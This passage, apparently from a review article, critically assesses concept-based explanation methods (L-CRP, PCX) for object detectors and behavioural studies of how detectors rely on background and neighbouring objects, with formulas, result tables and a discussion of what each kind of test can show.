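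They also applied Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues had developed for classifiers in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023). PCX lists the channel relevances of each training prediction and groups similar lists. The centre of each group is a prototype, a typical way of using concepts. For a new prediction, PCX finds the nearest prototype and shows which channels the network used more or less than usual. An unusual combination marks the prediction as an outlier.

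The car detections formed four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training samples, and Heydari and colleagues suggest treating new detections in that group as less reliable. For floods, they used ten groups, including long narrow floods, flooded plains and flooded streets.

In one image, the detector mistook a window on a roof for a white car. The most relevant channel responded to the side windows of white vehicles, and the network had used it far more than in the nearest prototype. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier, and the channel suggests why the detector made the mistake. This use of concept scores is promising because nobody has to inspect every detection. But this is a single example, and the study does not report how often PCX catches errors or wrongly flags correct detections.

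### Whether people understand the explanations

The L-CRP paper reports no user study. The closest evidence comes from Achtibat and colleagues, who tested CRP explanations of image classifiers. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They then recruited participants online, 25 for each explanation method, to judge whether the border had influenced a prediction.

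CRP users recognized the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. Grad-CAM came second with 74.9% and 52.6%, and guessing would give 50%. The improvement is large, but CRP users still saw an influence in more than a quarter of the cases where there was none.

Participants also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, possibly because it presents more information. But participants' ratings of clarity and confidence were poor indicators of their accuracy. Users of Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method, did little better than chance, yet they reported the highest confidence and rated it among the clearest methods.

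The task was easier than looking for context bias in a detector. Participants knew which artifact to look for and made only one yes-or-no judgement per image. Someone inspecting a street scene would have many objects to check and might not know which part of the surroundings to suspect.

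## Measuring how far detectors rely on background

To find out which surroundings a detector relies on, Dreyer and colleagues rank concepts by how much of their relevance lies outside the object. A concept's context score is the average fraction of its positive attribution that falls on the background. For concept $i$ and $n$ detections of one class, it is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)\,\bar m_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)}$$

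Here $a^+$ is the positive part of the concept-conditional heatmap at pixel $(p,q)$ of image $x_j$, and $\bar m$ is 1 outside the object and 0 inside it. Human annotations mark the object with a box for the detectors and an exact mask for the segmentation networks.

As an invented example, suppose a concept has 10 units of positive attribution in each of two images, with 2 units outside the box in the first image and 7 in the second. The fractions outside the box are 0.2 and 0.7, and the context score is their average, 0.45.

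In a late YOLOv6 layer with 512 channels, Dreyer and colleagues found background concepts for the class "person" that are typical of holiday photographs: kites, horses, beaches, and surfboards in splashing water.

### What the score depends on

Computing the score from activation maps would take less computation, but it would overstate how much the detector relies on context. One YOLOv6 channel responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a photograph of several giraffes, it is active on all of them, even when the user wants to explain the detection of only one. With three giraffes of equal size, about two thirds of the activation would lie outside the chosen box, and the skin pattern would look like a background feature. In the L-CRP heatmap, most of the relevance stays on the chosen giraffe.

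The score also has to be computed separately for each class. Another channel responds to a wave texture, which occurs in the water around boats but also in bed blankets and birds' feathers. This texture is background for a boat but part of the object for a bird, so an average over all classes would hide the difference.

A bounding box usually includes pixels that don't belong to the object. If a dog holds a frisbee in its mouth, part of the muzzle lies inside the frisbee's box, so any relevance there counts as relevance on the frisbee and the context score is too low. Exact masks avoid this but still follow the annotators' conventions. In COCO, for instance, a tap concept would count as context for a sink.

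### Checking the scores against altered backgrounds

To test the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues altered the background of an object and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. They call the result background sensitivity:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\frac{|R_i(x_j)-R_i(\tilde x_j)|}{\max\{|R_i(x_j)|,\,|R_i(\tilde x_j)|\}}$$

$R_i(x_j)$ is the concept's relevance in the original image, and $R_i(\tilde x_j)$ is its relevance after the alteration. The weight $w_j$ is the image's share of the concept's total relevance, so images where the concept is more relevant count for more. If a concept's relevance in one image falls from 4 to 1, the change for that image is 0.75.

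Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds of 60 random detections in eight ways. They used grey noise, coloured noise, plain grey or a random colour, either replacing the background completely or blending it half and half with the original. They computed context scores for the 50 most relevant concepts of each class, in three layers per network, and measured each concept on its 15 most relevant detections.

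If the context scores are right, concepts with a high score should also have high background sensitivity. The table compares the two for several ways of computing the context score. The error is the root mean square difference between context score and sensitivity, in percentage points. Latent LRP uses the layer's own coarse relevance map instead of a full-resolution heatmap, and the last two Grad-CAM rows are variants meant to give more precise locations.

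| Basis of the context score | UNet error | DeepLabV3+ error | YOLOv5 error | YOLOv6 error | Correlation, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP | 19.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 69.4% |
| Latent LRP | 21.2 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 66.8% |
| Activation | 47.6 | 35.5 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 65.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 27.8 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 23.1 | 24.7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.2 | 19.3 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 43.0% |
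| Spatially sensitive Grad-CAM | 25.9 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 40.1% |

L-CRP does best on every measure, but it leads in correlation by only 2.6 points over latent LRP and 4.3 over activation. Activation can correlate well and still have large errors because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 correlate perfectly with sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Activation may be nearly as good for finding which concepts use the background most, but L-CRP better estimates how much of a concept's relevance lies there.

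Even that advantage depends on treating the two quantities as if they were on the same scale. There is no strong reason to expect a concept with 30% of its relevance on the background to lose exactly 30% when the background changes, especially when half of the original background is still visible.

A more basic limitation is that both quantities come from relevance. Their agreement shows that the heatmaps are consistent with how relevance responds to a new background, but it doesn't by itself show that the concept affects the output. Sensitivity can also rise for channels that lie entirely on the object. Relevance starts from the class score, so if a new background halves that score and every channel keeps its share, every channel has a sensitivity of 0.5.

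### Removing the context

The more convincing evidence comes from intervening and measuring the output. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6's frisbee detections relied on channels that respond to dogs. When they painted a dog out of one photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee.

They also set the dog channels to zero while leaving the photographs unchanged. This lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% on average when a dog was present and had no significant effect otherwise. The comparison suggests that these channels do not respond to the frisbee itself. It is weaker evidence against side effects of zeroing, because a dog channel is probably already close to zero in a photograph without a dog.

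A 6% drop is small. For a frisbee with a logit of 2, it would lower the detector's confidence from about 88% to 87%, which would matter only for a detection close to the threshold. Painting out the dog had a much larger effect, perhaps because it removes the dog from every channel and layer at once. The artificial texture that replaces the dog could also interfere with the detection.

Surfboards gave a clearer result. Switching off person channels lowered the surfboard score more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the person score. The preprint's appendix shows four photographs in which zeroing three of the layer's 512 channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. These photographs and the painted-out dog are selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

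Dreyer and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the training data, where 97% of the images with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of the images with a person contain a surfboard. A network can therefore gain a lot from using people to find surfboards and little from the reverse. This explanation is plausible, but one pair of classes is not enough to establish it. People are also usually larger and easier to see than surfboards, so the detector may need less context to find them.

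### When context is useful evidence

Background can still help a detector. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 265 publications, many of which deliberately add context to improve detection. Context helps most when an object is hard to recognize because it is small, blurred or partly hidden. In a low-quality image, a keyboard may be unrecognizable on its own but obvious in front of a monitor. One of the review's examples is a car wheel that nobody could identify from a close crop.

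Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't let the information slip away* and argue that current detectors use the background too little. They trained a small module to recognize nine kinds of background, such as road, grass and sky, and added it to six detection transformers. Average precision on COCO, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, rose by 0.3 to 5.7 points.

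Some of that gain may come from the extra parameters. More importantly, objects tend to appear in the same surroundings in COCO's test photographs as in its training photographs, so a detector that relies on people to find surfboards does well on both. A better score on COCO therefore doesn't show whether the detector has learned useful context or context bias, which only causes errors when the surroundings change.

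A high context score doesn't show whether a detector's reliance on background is harmless or a bias. For example, a detector may rely on a person concept when it detects a surfboard. This is harmless if it also finds surfboards leaning against a wall with nobody nearby, and a problem if it doesn't. Users can use the context score to choose which change of surroundings to test, and the result of that test to judge whether the reliance is a bias.

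### Swapping backgrounds in newer detectors

L-CRP's detectors date from 2022 or earlier, but newer ones also fail when the surroundings change. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto photographs of other places. They tested five detectors, from the older Faster R-CNN to recent transformers and YOLO26.

They chose the backgrounds using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures whether two things appear together more often than chance would predict:

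$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ each appear in 10% of images, they would share 1% of images by chance, which gives an NPMI of 0. If they share 5%, the NPMI is about 0.54, and if they never appear together, it is −1. Pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

The main test used 1,079 photographs with a single object, each shown with 30 new backgrounds ranging from unusual to typical. The number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, by 227% for Faster R-CNN, and by amounts in between for the other three detectors. These increases are relative, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would now miss between 19 and 33.

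These figures are at the high end of what Zlotnikov and colleagues found. Their averages give rare, extreme pairings as much weight as common ones. When the researchers instead sorted backgrounds by how often the object and scene occur together, without correcting for chance, the average change ranged from a 15% decrease to a 23% increase. In a larger set that included photos with several objects, the increase was 24 to 72%.

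Plain-coloured backgrounds did less damage, changing the number of missed objects by −3% to 43%. Every detector did better with a plain colour than with a new natural scene in the larger set. If the detectors mainly relied on the familiar surroundings, a plain background should have done about as much damage as a new scene, so part of the damage probably comes from what the new scene adds, such as distracting textures.

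Pasted objects can also look unnatural, so Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending the edges and found the same general pattern with each. They then sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs by how well each matched its scene. Detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the worst-matching fifth than in the middle fifth. This supports the main result, although objects in unusual places may also be smaller or more hidden.

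Surprisingly, in the unaltered photographs, the detectors missed 8 to 23% more objects in the most typical fifth of scenes than in the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for familiar scenes, including lighting, scale and position, and do worse when an object only partly fits them. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it directly.

When the detector failed, it was usually because it produced no box for the object. In the least compatible fifth of the swapped backgrounds, the share of objects with at least one roughly matching box fell by 22.5%, even counting boxes with very low confidence. Where a matching box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3% on average. L-CRP can't explain the objects left without a box, because it works by tracing back a box's class score. For example, it can explain why a detector found a frisbee beside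 a dog, but not why the detector produces no box for the frisbee when the dog is absent.

### Unusual neighbours

The ContextShift test uses single objects, so it leaves out neighbouring objects such as dogs and surfers. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied neighbouring objects using NPMI between pairs of object classes. For each class, it compared photographs of the object with typical partners, such as a skateboard with a person, to photographs of it with atypical ones, such as a skateboard with a cat.

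They tested five families of models, of which two are detectors and the others recognize objects without necessarily locating them. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when objects appeared with others they don't usually accompany. For the detectors, the gap was 5.4 to 9.5 points. More training data did not narrow the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. Larger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

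The two sets contain different photographs, so the gap could partly reflect harder images. It also depends on how one defines which objects typically appear together. When Gairola and colleagues took the co-occurrence statistics from another dataset, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, though none disappeared.

For more control, they generated 5,523 artificial scenes, some with combinations of objects that never occur in COCO's training images, such as a toaster and a giraffe. In an early version of this benchmark, people named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes with these combinations. The accuracy of a classifier built on the image model DINOv3 fell from 98% to 67%. Since people could still recognize the objects, the drop came from the model.

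Gairola and colleagues also tested a remedy, which pastes extra objects into training images and favours unusual partners. If the largest object in an image has class $a$, the method pastes an object of class $j$ with probability

$$P(j\mid a)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta A(a,j)\big),\qquad A(a,j)=\frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

Their setting of $\beta = 3.5$ makes a partner with an NPMI of −0.2 almost three times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.4. Training ends with a small number of generated atypical scenes.

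The benefit on real photographs was modest. The Co-DINO detector's gap fell from 9.2 points with standard training to 8.5, and its average precision for objects in unusual combinations rose from 44.0 to 45.5. The DINOv3 classifier's gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.9. On the artificial scenes, the classifier's gap fell from 22.2 points to −0.8, but most of that improvement came from pasting itself, since pasting objects without favouring unusual combinations had already reduced the gap to −0.7.

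### What each kind of test can find

Unlike L-CRP, these behavioural tests measure how often a change of surroundings leads to errors across thousands of images, and show that the problem persists in recent architectures, including transformers. Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated errors by only one detector, in a few selected photographs.

However, the behavioural tests reveal little about why a detector made a particular error. If a detector misses a surfboard on a new background, the test does not show whether it had relied on the surfer, the spray or the horizon. L-CRP can identify a particular channel, which the user can then switch off without altering the image. It can also reveal reliance on context while detections are still correct.

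Each approach could be used to check the other. If context scores measure a real dependence, changing the background should make the detector miss objects most often when their detections rely on high-scoring concepts. None of the three studies tests this prediction. Testing it would be a stronger check on the context score than background sensitivity is, because it would compare the score with the detector's errors instead of with another measure of relevance.
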